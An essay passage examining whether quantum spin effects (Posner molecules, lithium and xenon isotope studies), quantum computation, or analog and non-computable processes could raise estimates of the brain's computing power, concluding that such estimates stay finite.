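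Even one second is about 10^13 times longer than Tegmark's estimate for microtubules, and much longer than a spike. But Fisher's clusters have to travel. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a Posner molecule would take about 14 hours to drift a centimetre through water. By the same figures, it would drift about 45 micrometres in a second, far enough to reach a neighbouring cell. However, the neuron would also have to take up the cluster, dissolve it and build a new one within that second. Dimers would allow more time, but they would need their own binding rule, because Fisher worked out his for clusters with six phosphates.

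### Reading out the spins

A nucleus that hardly interacts with its surroundings also has little effect on them. In the Earth's magnetic field, flipping a phosphorus spin changes its energy by about 6 × 10^-31 joules, roughly seven billion times less than the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature. That is too little energy for spins to push clusters together or apart.

Fisher's mechanism avoids this problem because the spins only determine which rotations are possible, while the energy comes from chemical binding, which releases about an electronvolt. Hydrogen gas has such a link between spin and rotation, since its molecules exist in two forms that differ in both nuclear spin state and rotation. But Player and Hore object that magnetic interactions can quickly convert one form into the other in larger molecules, and any rule based on the distinction would then stop working.

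The binding rule also requires the cluster to keep its symmetry, but in earlier simulations, Agarwal and colleagues found that the Posner molecule constantly changes shape and mostly lacks the required symmetry axis. Adams and Petruccione (2025), in *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition*, are sympathetic to the proposal but say it lacks a convincing way to turn spin states into biological effects. They suggest that the nuclei might store information and pass it to electrons, whose spins are known to affect some chemical reactions. This would require an electron spin near the phosphorus nuclei, which the original mechanism does not include.

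### Lithium isotopes in rats

Isotopes of an element have almost identical chemistry but differ in mass and often in nuclear spin, so comparing them is a way to test whether spin matters. Fisher was interested in lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, because two lithium ions might replace the calcium at the centre of a Posner molecule and disturb the phosphorus spins.

He cited a 1986 study in which mother rats seemed to become more attentive to their young when given lithium-6 and less attentive when given lithium-7. The study was poorly controlled, however. The observations were subjective, the dose varied widely, and there is no indication that the observers were kept from knowing which isotope each rat received.

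Fisher later helped run a better experiment, reported in *Differential effects of lithium isotopes in a ketamine-induced hyperactivity model of mania* (2020). Ettenberg, Ayala and colleagues fed 80 male rats controlled doses of lithium-6, lithium-7, ordinary lithium or table salt for 41 days. During the last 11 days, most of the rats also received ketamine, which makes rats more active. The researchers measured this activity for an hour on each of the last four days.

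On the first day of testing, all three forms of lithium reduced the hyperactivity by similar amounts. By the fourth day, lithium-6 worked better and for longer. At the peak of ketamine's effect, 25 minutes into the session, the 16 rats on lithium-6 were significantly less active than any other group on ketamine. Averaged over the whole session and both days, the difference between the ketamine groups narrowly missed statistical significance. (The paper prints the probability as 0.61, but its other figures imply about 0.06.)

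This is reasonable evidence that the isotopes act differently in rats, but it does not show that spin is the reason. The rats' blood contained similar amounts of lithium, but their brains may not have. *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity* (Delacour, Deline and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1984 study in which rat cortex took up about 1.5 times as much lithium-6 as lithium-7. Newer measurements in mitochondria, isolated nerve endings and cultured neurons showed no such preference. Delacour and colleagues list no behavioural study that repeats the ketamine experiment.

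Experiments on lithium's likely targets have mostly found little difference between its isotopes. The isotopes had the same effect on two enzymes that researchers often suspect of mediating lithium's benefits. *Effects of natural Lithium and Lithium isotopes on voltage gated sodium channel* reports no significant difference in one type of neuron-like cell and very small differences in another. By contrast, a 2025 preprint, *Giant and Opposite Lithium Isotope Effects on Rat Hippocampus Synaptic Activity*, reports that the isotopes had large, opposite effects on electrical signalling in rat brain tissue. If other laboratories confirm that result, lithium isotope effects will be harder to dismiss as a quirk of a few behavioural experiments, but the result still would not show that Posner molecules cause them.

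### Lithium isotopes in calcium phosphate

A test-tube experiment tested something closer to Fisher's mechanism. Straub, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for a possible quantum effect*, added calcium to body-temperature solutions that each contained phosphate and one lithium isotope, then shone a laser through them for five minutes as particles formed. Fisher was again a co-author.

When the starting solution had a pH of 7.4, the isotopes gave the same result. At pH 8.1, the particles were the same size, but the lithium-7 solution scattered more light, which suggests that it contained more large particles. The researchers saw the effect only in a narrow pH range. They interpret it as a sign that the lithium nucleus affects how readily Posner molecules bind.

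*Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution* (2023) had found a difference in the same direction at pH 7.5 and 7.6. The two isotopes also changed how much calcium mitochondria could store. The teams shared members, so this is not an independent replication.

The solutions contained lithium at 250 millimoles per litre, about 600 times the lowest concentration that doctors aim for in patients' blood. The experiment did not measure spin coherence or entanglement. Posner molecules may not have been present, since Straub and colleagues say chemists still do not know the exact composition of the earliest calcium phosphate clusters. In *Hyperpolarized NMR Combined with Quantum Mechanical Simulations Reveal Atomistic Structures*, Pötzl, Turhan and colleagues (2025) have started to investigate that composition by combining magnetic measurements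 with simulations.

Mass is another possible explanation. Lithium-7 is about 17% heavier than lithium-6, which slightly changes how the atoms vibrate in a chemical bond. Ma and Wang cite another laboratory study of calcium phosphate that explained a small lithium isotope effect this way. Measuring the phosphorus spins directly in the conditions where the isotopes behave differently would be a useful next step.

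### Xenon and calcium

Xenon is an anaesthetic gas that reacts with very little, which makes its isotopes attractive for this kind of test. Ma and Wang describe a 2018 mouse experiment by Li and colleagues (not the team that tested microtubule drugs) in which xenon isotopes with different nuclear spins differed in anaesthetic strength. Xenon-129 has spin 1/2 and xenon-132 has spin 0. The difference in strength did not seem to come from how easily electric fields distort the atoms, a property that affects how strongly xenon binds to proteins.

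This may be better evidence than the lithium results that spin matters, because these two isotopes differ in mass by only about 2%. But it does not particularly favour Fisher's proposal, in which xenon has no role. Electron spins in short-lived reactive molecules could also respond to a xenon nucleus, without Posner molecules or lasting entanglement. In April 2026 Ma and Wang said that the xenon and lithium results still needed to be extended and verified.

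An experiment with calcium provided evidence against the proposal. Calcium-43 has spin 7/2, so Fisher expected it to disturb the phosphorus spins in a Posner molecule. According to Ma and Wang, researchers deepened anaesthesia in mice by lowering the calcium in the fluid-filled spaces of their brains, then injected either calcium-43 or ordinary calcium-40. Both isotopes reversed the effect, with no significant difference between them. A single injection may not replace much of the calcium inside neurons, so this is weaker evidence than a long feeding study would provide, but a difference between the isotopes could have supported Fisher's proposal.

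### What the spins would add to a compute estimate

Fisher's proposal relies on ordinary quantum mechanics, with no new law of collapse and nothing non-computable. It could therefore raise estimates of the brain's computing power, but they would remain finite.

The increase is hard to calculate because Fisher does not say how many Posner molecules a neuron contains or how often they bind. If each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses held one molecule, there would be about 10^15 to 10^16 spins. If two molecules met each time a spike reached a synapse, there would be 10^13 to 10^15 meetings per second across the brain. At each meeting, the molecules would either bind or not. A computer could simulate that outcome with a random number and a few other operations, which fits within the 1 to 100 operations per spike that Carlsmith already allows.

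Entanglement between pairs of clusters need not make simulation much harder. In Fisher's example with two neurons, the formula for the joint probability uses only the probabilities of the different pseudospins, with no interference between them. A simulation could produce the same correlations by giving both neurons the same random numbers. Entanglement of this kind also cannot carry a message from one neuron to the other.

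Simulation could be harder if phosphates from broken clusters formed new ones and many clusters became entangled at once. Fully describing ten entangled clusters, with 60 spins in total, could take about 10^18 amplitudes. The computing power needed therefore depends much more on how many clusters are entangled together than on how many the brain contains.

Fisher suggests that such groups might allow complex quantum processing, but he proposes no algorithm for them and names no problem they would help a person solve. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) examines how entanglement could change the chance of binding and make neurons fire together. This would raise a compute estimate substantially only if the coordinated firing also helped with a task in a way that shared random numbers could not.

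## What it would cost to imitate a quantum computer in the brain

If the brain is a quantum computer, a classical computer could still imitate it in principle. The computation required might add only a little to Carlsmith's estimate, or it might exceed what any classical computer could ever supply, depending on how many qubits the brain entangles at once and what it does with them.

### Why the estimate stays finite

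Computer scientists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class BQP contains the yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer can make the chance of error as small as desired. The class PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

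Every problem in BQP is also in PSPACE. The amplitude of an outcome is the sum of the amplitudes of all the routes to it, so a Turing machine can work out one route, add its amplitude to a running total, erase its work and start on the next. It never has to store more than one route, but it can take a very long time. If the state splits in two at each of 100 steps, there are 2^100 routes, or about 10^30. A machine that handled 10^18 routes a second would need about 40,000 years.

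The compute estimate for a brain that runs on standard quantum mechanics, without Orch OR's non-computable collapse, is therefore finite.

### Fifty qubits and three hundred

The most direct way to simulate n qubits is to store all 2^n amplitudes and update them at every step. De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues did this for 50 qubits in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025), the first simulation of that size that could run any quantum program. Storing the 50 qubits' roughly 10^15 amplitudes at full precision, 16 bytes each, takes 18,000 terabytes. The supercomputer, JUPITER, had only an eighth of that available, so the team compressed each amplitude to 2 bytes.

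Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed. A state of 300 qubits has about 10^90 amplitudes, ten billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The number of calculations grows just as fast, because an operation on a single qubit generally changes every amplitude. The arithmetic comes to about 14 floating point operations per amplitude. If the brain performed 1,000 such operations a second, or one per millisecond, a direct simulation would need

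14 × 2^n × 1,000 FLOP/s

| Qubits | Amplitudes | FLOP/s needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10^9 | 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's main range |
| 43 | 10^13 | 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's main range |
| 50 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^19 | |
| 56 | 7 × 10^16 | 10^21 | Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that the brain's tasks need more |
| 300 | 2 × 10^90 | 3 × 10^94 | |

### Why 2^n is not a minimum

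These figures are for what one general method requires. Few experts expect anyone to find a fast method that works for every quantum computation, but nobody has proved that none exists. Aaronson (2022) explains in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?* that researchers can almost never prove that a problem needs many elementary steps, on either a quantum or a classical computer.

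Some quantum computations need far less computing power and memory to simulate than 2^n suggests. In July 2026 IBM announced that its 70-qubit processor had reached the threshold of quantum advantage, meaning that it could do something classical computers could not practically match. By November a team that included researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University had matched it on a 64-qubit test using eight graphics processors, according to the Taiwanese news report *古典電腦逆襲 效能追平並超越IBM 70量子位元實驗* (何, 2026). Their simulation took about as long as IBM's hardware and was more accurate, with a fidelity of at least 0.908 compared with 0.349 for IBM's, where 1 is perfect. Storing all 2^64 amplitudes would have taken about 130,000 times the memory available on the JUPITER supercomputer.

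The shortcut was possible because IBM's error-detection scheme had pushed operations called T gates towards the end of the program. T gates are one reason quantum programs are hard to simulate. Without them, a classical computer can quickly simulate even heavily entangled qubits, so having them near the end left much less hard computation to do.

Another IBM chip has so far stayed ahead of classical computers. Researchers at BlueQubit used 61 of its qubits to draw a million samples from a random quantum program in 19 seconds. IT之家's *IBM量子处理器仅用19秒完成百万次采样，挑战超级计算机110年任务* (2026) gives their estimate that a classical computer would need 1.2 × 10^27 operations, or about 110 years on the Frontier supercomputer. To match the chip's speed, it would have to perform 6 × 10^25 operations per second, far above Carlsmith's range. But this too is an estimate for one classical method, and a better method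 could lower it.

### Small groups of qubits

Simulation takes much less computation if the qubits are not all entangled with one another. If 300 qubits form 30 separate groups of 10, a computer needs to track only 30 × 2^10 amplitudes, or about 31,000, instead of 10^90. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons had its own group of 10 qubits and performed 1,000 operations a second on it, simulating all of them would take about 10^18 FLOP/s, only about ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. With 20 qubits per neuron, it would take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

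The groups need not be completely separate. De Raedt and colleagues describe methods that store a weakly entangled state as many small, linked tables, and others that cut a program into pieces and recombine the results. Cutting has allowed simulations of up to 64 qubits with modest computing resources, though the resources needed grow exponentially with the number of links cut. Rojas (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Simulates 104-Qubit Fault-Tolerant Quantum Processor on JUPITER Supercomputer* that NVIDIA simulated a 104-qubit processor on JUPITER in October 2026. No computer could store 2^104 amplitudes, so the simulation must have relied on special features of the processor or its program.

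Short-lived states take little computing power to imitate, for a similar reason. Decoherence breaks up a superposition before many operations can spread it across many qubits, and a computer can imitate what is left with a random choice between ordinary states. If superpositions in microtubules last only 10^-13 seconds, as Tegmark calculated, they would add almost nothing to the estimate. Imitating the brain's quantum states would take a lot of computing power only if the brain kept large groups of qubits entangled through many operations, which is especially hard in a warm, wet cell.

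### What quantum computers are good at

A quantum system can take a lot of computation to simulate and still not help with thinking. Measuring a quantum computer gives only one result, so it can't simply try every possible answer at once and pick the best. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel without knowing in advance which answer is right. In a 2022 survey, Aaronson finds that quantum algorithms with an exponential advantage are few and specialised. They include algorithms for factoring large numbers, solving some related problems in algebra, and simulating quantum physics and chemistry. Peter Shor's factoring algorithm depends on a hidden repeating pattern in the problem.

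The gain is much smaller for general search. To find one marked item among N, a classical computer has to check about N items, while Lov Grover's quantum algorithm takes about √N steps, and no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better. Hameroff and Penrose assume a rate of ten million steps a second for tubulin. At that rate, Grover's algorithm could search about 10^14 possibilities in one second. If each check took 100 operations, a classical computer would need 10^16 FLOP/s to match this, which is within Carlsmith's range. The total would be far higher if every neuron ran its own search, but each search would have to stay coherent for a full second.

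A quantum speedup in learning would be more relevant to a brain. For some years researchers hoped that quantum computers would speed up much of machine learning exponentially. Aaronson describes how his student Ewin Tang, and then others, found classical algorithms fast enough to remove the exponential advantage of many of the quantum ones.

A recent theorem supports the view that large gains need special structure. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, settled a question from 2009 with a proof that an Anthropic model found and the proof checker Lean verified. The theorem concerns quantum algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question by looking up bits of their input. If an algorithm makes T look-ups, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. Turturean proved that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least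 one bit substantially influences its value. A classical program can repeatedly look up the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, conclude that classical computers can efficiently simulate these algorithms on most inputs.

"Efficiently" has a technical meaning here. For an algorithm with ten look-ups, Turturean's formula guarantees an answer accurate to within 0.1 on 90% of inputs after at most 7 × 10^34 classical look-ups, a bound too large to be useful in a compute estimate. The theorem also covers only typical random inputs, and sights and sounds are not random. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, points out that it does not affect factoring, the simulation of physics or some search problems. Still, anyone who proposes that the brain gains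 much from quantum computing should be able to say which structure in its problems a quantum algorithm would exploit.

People are bad at factoring large numbers and at predicting the behaviour of molecules, two problems for which fast quantum algorithms are known. Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006), in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?*, found no evidence that brains solve comparable problems as fast as a quantum computer could. They add that an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with the size of the problem may still be slower on the small problems that people usually face. For example, a method that takes 9,000 × n^7 steps is slower than one that takes 2^n steps for every n up to 53.

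### Factoring 65,531

Even if the brain used a quantum algorithm, a computer could match its performance by another method. De Raedt and colleagues mention an earlier simulation of Shor's original algorithm that factored 65,531 on a supercomputer, which had to imitate 48 qubits, with about 3 × 10^14 amplitudes. A person could factor the same number with pencil and paper by trying the primes in order, because it is divisible by 19, the eighth prime.

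This is the most extreme kind of example, since quantum computers have a real advantage only on much larger numbers. But it shows that imitating a machine can take far more computation than doing its job. Estimates of the brain's computing power are about doing the job, so the computation needed to simulate the brain's qubits would matter only if every classical method for the same cognitive task also needed a great deal of it. Programs on ordinary hardware now do well at many tasks that once seemed to need a brain, including research mathematics.

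### A machine with qubits

If some human ability depended on 300 entangled qubits and no classical shortcut existed, the classical estimate would be hopelessly large. Engineers could instead use qubits to build the part that a classical computer couldn't imitate. A quantum computer performs in one operation what a direct classical simulation of n qubits does in 14 × 2^n operations. Aaronson (2013) notes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that, as far as anyone knows, a quantum computer could efficiently simulate any physical process.

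An estimate in FLOP/s alone would no longer make sense. It would also have to specify how many qubits the machine needs, how many operations it must perform on them each second and how low its error rate must be. Errors are a serious practical obstacle. By the end of BlueQubit's experiment, only about 0.23% of the ideal quantum signal remained.

If the brain's advantage were only the square-root speedup of Grover's algorithm, ordinary chips might be a better replacement than a quantum computer. Quantum error correction takes so many extra qubits and operations that Aaronson expects it to be a very long time, if ever, before a speedup of that size is useful in practice.

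### Chance events in neurons

The claim that some of the brain's randomness is quantum is much weaker than the claim that the brain performs quantum computation. Chance partly determines whether a synapse releases its chemical messenger when a spike arrives, and when the channels that let sodium into a neuron open and close. In a 2013 essay, Aaronson quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody knew how much of this randomness came from quantum fluctuations and how much from ordinary heat.

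Whether the brain's randomness is quantum or classical makes no difference to a compute estimate, because a computer can imitate either kind with random numbers. If a synapse releases its messenger 30% of the time, the computer can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and simulate a release whenever the number is below 0.3.

Much of this randomness may not matter to the brain. Litt and colleagues cite evidence that recording spikes to the nearest millisecond captures nearly all the information they carry, so smaller variations in timing are mostly noise.

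Entangled particles are slightly harder to simulate. Experiments since the 1980s have confirmed that measurements on two separated particles can match more often than any random numbers fixed in advance would allow. A simulation can reproduce these matches because it can calculate both results together.

### Whether anyone could copy a particular brain

In his essay, Aaronson also asks whether quantum mechanics might make it impossible to copy an individual brain. The no-cloning theorem states that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine could turn a qubit in state 0 or state 1 into two qubits in that same state. Quantum mechanics acts on each part of a superposition separately, so the machine would turn a qubit with amplitude a for 0 and b for 1 into a pair with amplitude a for 00 and b for 11. Two independent copies would also have amplitude ab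 for each of 01 and 10, so the machine would have produced an entangled pair instead of a copy.

In the interview *Scott Aaronson On The Relevance Of Quantum Mechanics To Brain Preservation*, Aaronson told Cerullo that the question is whether the brain divides neatly into two layers. One would be a digital layer, such as the wiring and synapse strengths, which a future scanner could read and copy. The other would be thermal noise, which a copy could safely replace with different noise. If the brain doesn't divide this way, chaos might amplify microscopic quantum details until they changed a person's decisions, and no scanner could record all of those details without disturbing them.

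Aaronson explores a version in which some of these details, which he calls "freebits", cannot be predicted even as probabilities. These would have to have survived undisturbed since the beginning of the universe, perhaps carried part of the way by light left over from the Big Bang. He is sceptical of the idea and suggests that physicists could refute it by showing that every relevant quantum state has a more recent, measurable origin, or biologists could do so by finding that microscopic changes take too long to affect a decision.

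Such a discovery would matter a great deal to anyone who hoped to upload a particular person's mind to a computer. It would not affect how much computing power would be enough to match human abilities, because the machine would not have to be any particular person. Aaronson says freebits would give the brain no extra computing power. He sees no reason why someone couldn't build a second brain that passed for human in conversation and even fooled many people into thinking it was the original.

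The no-cloning theorem also applies only to unknown states. Anyone who knows how to prepare a quantum state can prepare it again. Genes, growth and learning build a capable brain in each generation without copying the quantum state of an earlier brain. If human abilities depended on special quantum states, human development would have to include a repeatable way of making them, and the theorem would not stop a machine from using the same procedure.

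## Non-computable processes without quantum collapse

Penrose places the non-computable step in the collapse of a quantum state, but other proposals do not involve collapse. Some rely on classical physics, in which a voltage or a length can take any value on a continuous scale and so has infinitely many decimal places. Others come from biology and are based on the claim that living things do something no algorithm can fully capture.

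### A weight with infinitely many digits

In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Siegelmann and Sontag studied networks with a fixed number of simple artificial neurons. At each step, every neuron multiplies its inputs by constants called weights and adds up the results. It outputs the total, or 0 if the total is below 0 and 1 if it is above 1. The network's computing power depends on what kind of numbers its weights are. The table combines Siegelmann and Sontag's results with one from *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018).

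| Weights | What the network can compute |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers | Whatever a finite automaton can, which is a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape |
| Fractions | Whatever a Turing machine can |
| Any real numbers | The answers to any set of yes-or-no questions, including the halting problem |

A small example shows where the extra power comes from. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let one weight be

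w = 0.24422...

where the nth digit is 4 if program n eventually halts and 2 if it runs for ever. To find out about program 3, the network multiplies w by 10 and drops the whole-number part, then does the same again. This turns 0.24422... into 0.4422... and then 0.422... The first digit is now 4, so program 3 halts.

The network reads the answer from the weight, which already contains the answer to every halting question, instead of computing it. Siegelmann and Sontag's own construction is similar but more elaborate. One weight, written in base 9, encodes a circuit for every possible length of question, and all the other weights can be fractions. The code uses only the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which leaves gaps between the possible values, so the neurons never have to distinguish two nearly equal numbers. Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*,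 later showed that a network's power depends on how much information its weights contain.

It is hard to see how a synapse could acquire such a weight, because neither evolution nor learning has access to the answers. To look up program 100, the network would also need a weight accurate to 100 decimal places, because each multiplication increases any error tenfold. If a synapse one micrometre wide stored the weight as its width, the fourth decimal place would correspond to about the width of an atom.

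A defender could answer that synapses keep changing, so no single weight has to hold infinite information. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks with changing weights can be just as powerful, even if each weight is only ever 0 or 1. But the schedule of changes then has to contain the infinite information. If the changes follow a computable rule, a Turing machine can imitate the whole network.

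Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that the number of digits of precision a computer needs to reproduce a network's output over T steps grows only in proportion to T. An ordinary computer with rounded weights could therefore match the network's behaviour over any finite period. They suggested that their networks might answer Penrose's challenge to standard models of computing, but conceded that infinite precision may have nothing to do with human cognition, because researchers often regard neurons as low-precision devices.

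### What noise takes away

Real neurons are also noisy. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that even a tiny amount of any realistic kind of noise reduces these networks to finite automata, even if their weights are exact real numbers and they have unlimited time. The proof requires only that the network answer correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed amount. Noise makes neighbouring states hard to tell apart, so only finitely many remain reliably distinct, and digits too fine to distinguish from the noise are useless.

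Being a finite automaton is not much of a limitation in practice. Every laptop is one, because its memory is finite. Noise prevents a network from computing things a Turing machine cannot, but it can leave the network with a great deal of ordinary computing power.

The result is harsher for Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and so occasionally produces very large errors. Maass and Sontag showed in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a network with such noise cannot even reliably tell whether an arbitrarily long string of 0s and 1s began with a 0. At each step, noise removes at least a fraction c of the difference that the first symbol made to the network's state, so at most (1 − c)^r of that difference is left after r steps. If c is 0.001, the network can no longer identify the first symbol with 90% reliability after about 220 steps.

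People remember their childhoods, so c must be extremely small for a brain, presumably because many neurons and synapses share each memory. The theorem applies to strings of unlimited length, so it does not limit what a brain can do in 80 years.

Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, extend the point to physical systems in general. They define a system's memory as the maximum information it can carry from one moment to the next. For a single quantity that varies between 0 and 1 with noise of size ε, memory grows only as the logarithm of 1/ε, so making the noise a thousand times smaller adds about 10 bits. Some noiseless systems have long-run behaviour that no computer can calculate, even as probabilities, but Braverman and colleagues proved that random noise of any size makes those probabilities computable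 in bounded systems.

This assumes that the noise is ordinary randomness. Someone could propose that it contains a non-computable pattern, but that would require an unknown law, much like the one Penrose is looking for.

### How many bits a neuron can hold

Heat sets a limit on how precisely a neuron's voltage can carry information. It makes the voltage across a membrane fluctuate by about

√(kT/C)

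where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and C is the membrane's capacitance, its ability to store charge. With a typical capacitance of 10^-10 farads, the fluctuation at body temperature is about 6.5 millionths of a volt. The voltage ranges over roughly a tenth of a volt, so it has about 15,000 distinguishable levels, or 14 bits. Ion channels and synapses add much more noise. If the total is a thousandth of a volt, only 6 or 7 bits remain.

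A standard 32-bit floating point number has 24 bits of precision, so the arithmetic counted in a FLOP/s figure is already more precise than the voltage it represents. Because the voltage differs between branches of a neuron, a good model may need many such numbers, but each needs only finitely many digits.

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used electron microscopes to measure synapses in the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. They looked for places where one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses had experienced the same activity, so they should have been equally strong, and any difference between them would show how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

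In 17 such pairs, the two synapses were nearly the same size, and size is a good guide to strength. The typical variation within a pair was about 8%, while sizes across the whole sample varied 60-fold. That range could contain about 26 sizes that an ideal observer could tell apart 69% of the time, or 4.7 bits per synapse. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to only one spike in ten would have to average over about 1,300 spikes to achieve this precision.

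One estimate puts the minimum at 4.7 bits per synapse, but *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower range of 1.9 to 3.4 bits. At 4.7 bits each, 10^15 synapses would hold about 600 terabytes. Other molecules in a synapse might store more information, but they are also subject to noise.

### A wave with a non-computable height

The wave equation is a familiar equation of classical physics that describes how sound, among other things, spreads through air. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave obeying this equation can start in a shape that a computer can calculate to any accuracy and develop into one that no computer can calculate that way.

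The idea is easiest to follow for a spherical wave that starts at rest. Let f(r) be its initial height at distance r from the centre, and let waves travel one unit of distance per unit of time. After one unit of time, the height at the centre is

f(1) + f′(1)

where f′ is the slope of f. The wave therefore turns a slope into a height, and a curve can have a computable height but a non-computable slope.

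To build one, let a computer run all programs a few steps at a time, and let a(n) be the number of the nth program that it finds to halt. For each n, add this ripple to the curve near r = 1:

2^(−a(n)) × 2^(−n) × sin(2^n (r − 1))

The nth ripple is never higher than 2^(−n), so a computer can calculate f to any accuracy by adding up enough ripples. But the slope of the nth ripple at r = 1 is 2^(−a(n)). These slopes add up to a number whose kth binary digit is 1 if program k halts and 0 if it does not. No computer can calculate that number, so none can calculate the height at the centre.

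Nobody could use this to solve the halting problem. Each ripple is half as wide as the one before, so for a wave about a metre across, the 36th would be narrower than an atom, and air is not continuous at that scale. A builder could not safely leave out the finest ripples, because any of them might encode whether an important program halts. Somebody would also have to measure a height precisely enough to read the answer from its digits. Braverman and colleagues argue more generally that our ability to prepare and measure a physical process limits its power as a computer.

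Pour-El and Richards themselves found that the problem disappears if physicists compare waves by energy instead of height. Energy depends on slope, so by that standard the initial wave was not computable.

### How much information fits in a brain

Even a noiseless brain could not use infinitely many digits. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein, reasoning from the behaviour of black holes, proposed in 1981 that a region of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most

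2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For 1.5 kilograms of matter in a sphere of radius 6.7 centimetres, about the size of a brain, the limit is 2.6 × 10^42 bits. Ordinary thermodynamics gives a much lower figure for matter at body temperature. The entropy of 1.5 kilograms of water corresponds to only about 6 × 10^26 bits.

The bound rules out a synapse with an infinitely precise weight and means that a brain has a finite number of distinguishable states. If a fixed rule determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, a finite table could contain that rule to any required accuracy, and a Turing machine could follow the table.

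This is a very weak kind of computability. The table could have as many as 2^(2.6 × 10^42) rows, and the bound provides no method for filling them in or for replacing them with a shorter program. Penrose could accept the bound and still hold that a single law governs brains of every possible size and that no program could calculate its consequences for all of them. The bound also doesn't help much with a compute estimate, because it limits how much information a brain can contain, not how many operations its work requires.

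### Why chaos is a different problem

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If the differences between two copies of a brain doubled every 50 milliseconds, they would grow about a millionfold each second. To predict the brain for one more second, scientists would have to measure its starting state about a million times more precisely. They would soon need to know the positions of individual molecules, and longer predictions would require even greater precision.

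Chaos makes prediction hard because the starting state can't be measured precisely enough. A computer given the exact starting state would need only about 20 more bits of precision for each extra second of prediction. Braverman and colleagues therefore distinguish chaos from non-computability, which would remain even if the starting state were known perfectly.

A machine can match a brain's abilities without predicting what that brain will do. Heat constantly disturbs neurons, and a slammed door or a bad night's sleep disturbs them far more, yet people can still speak and do arithmetic. Abilities this stable cannot depend on the microscopic details that chaos amplifies, so a simulation does not need to reproduce those details.

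### Whether an algorithm can tell what matters

The arguments from biology do not depend on infinite precision. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Organisms live in a "large world", in which countless things might matter and few problems are clearly defined.
2. Before an organism can apply rules to a problem, it has to pick out what is relevant to its goals.
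3. An algorithm works in a "small world" of symbols and rules that somebody has laid down in advance. An algorithm for choosing those symbols and rules would need a small world of its own, and so on without end.
4. Organisms do pick out what is relevant. Even bacteria swim towards food and away from poison.
5. They must therefore do it by a process that is not an algorithm.

Jaeger and colleagues trace this ability to the way living things make themselves. For instance, a cell's enzymes help build its membrane, which keeps the enzymes together. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that no algorithm can completely describe a system whose parts produce one another in this circular way. If he is right, the physical Church–Turing thesis is false. An organism can also die, which gives it goals of its own, while a machine's goals come from outside.

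The argument depends mostly on its third step, which seems to prove too much. If every choice of what matters required an earlier choice, organisms could not get started either. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that in bacteria, this regress stops at an automatic response that evolved through trial and error over many generations. A program can also start with a crude way of sorting its inputs and improve it by trial and error. They reply that a program searches a space of possibilities fixed in advance, while evolution creates new possibilities. But a program that controls a robot receives unexpected inputs from the same world as an organism does.

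Circular organisation is not obviously a barrier either. If x = y/2 + 1 and y = x/2 + 1, each quantity depends on the other, but a computer can start from any guess and repeat the calculation until both settle at 2. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish such feedback from parts that build one another, none of which can work until the others exist. A real cell avoids this problem by inheriting working parts from its parent, and a simulation could start with working parts too.

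Jaeger and colleagues also say that their account needs no new forces or laws of physics. If the known laws are computable, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a cell should behave as the cell might, apart from chance events. Jaeger and colleagues hold that physical laws make life possible without determining its course. Chance could determine what the laws do not, and computers can imitate chance. If something else determines it, that sounds like the new influence they say they do not need.

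Their most important concession for a compute estimate is that algorithms can mimic or approximate the process. They claim that no algorithm captures it completely, but this would affect the estimate only if a machine failed at some task without the missing part. They do say that algorithms cannot frame problems for themselves or truly improvise, which is easier to test.

By late 2026 AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such an agent has to work out for itself which of thousands of files to read, which error message matters and when to abandon a failing plan. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the theory of relevance realization into principles for AI systems that reason over large amounts of information.

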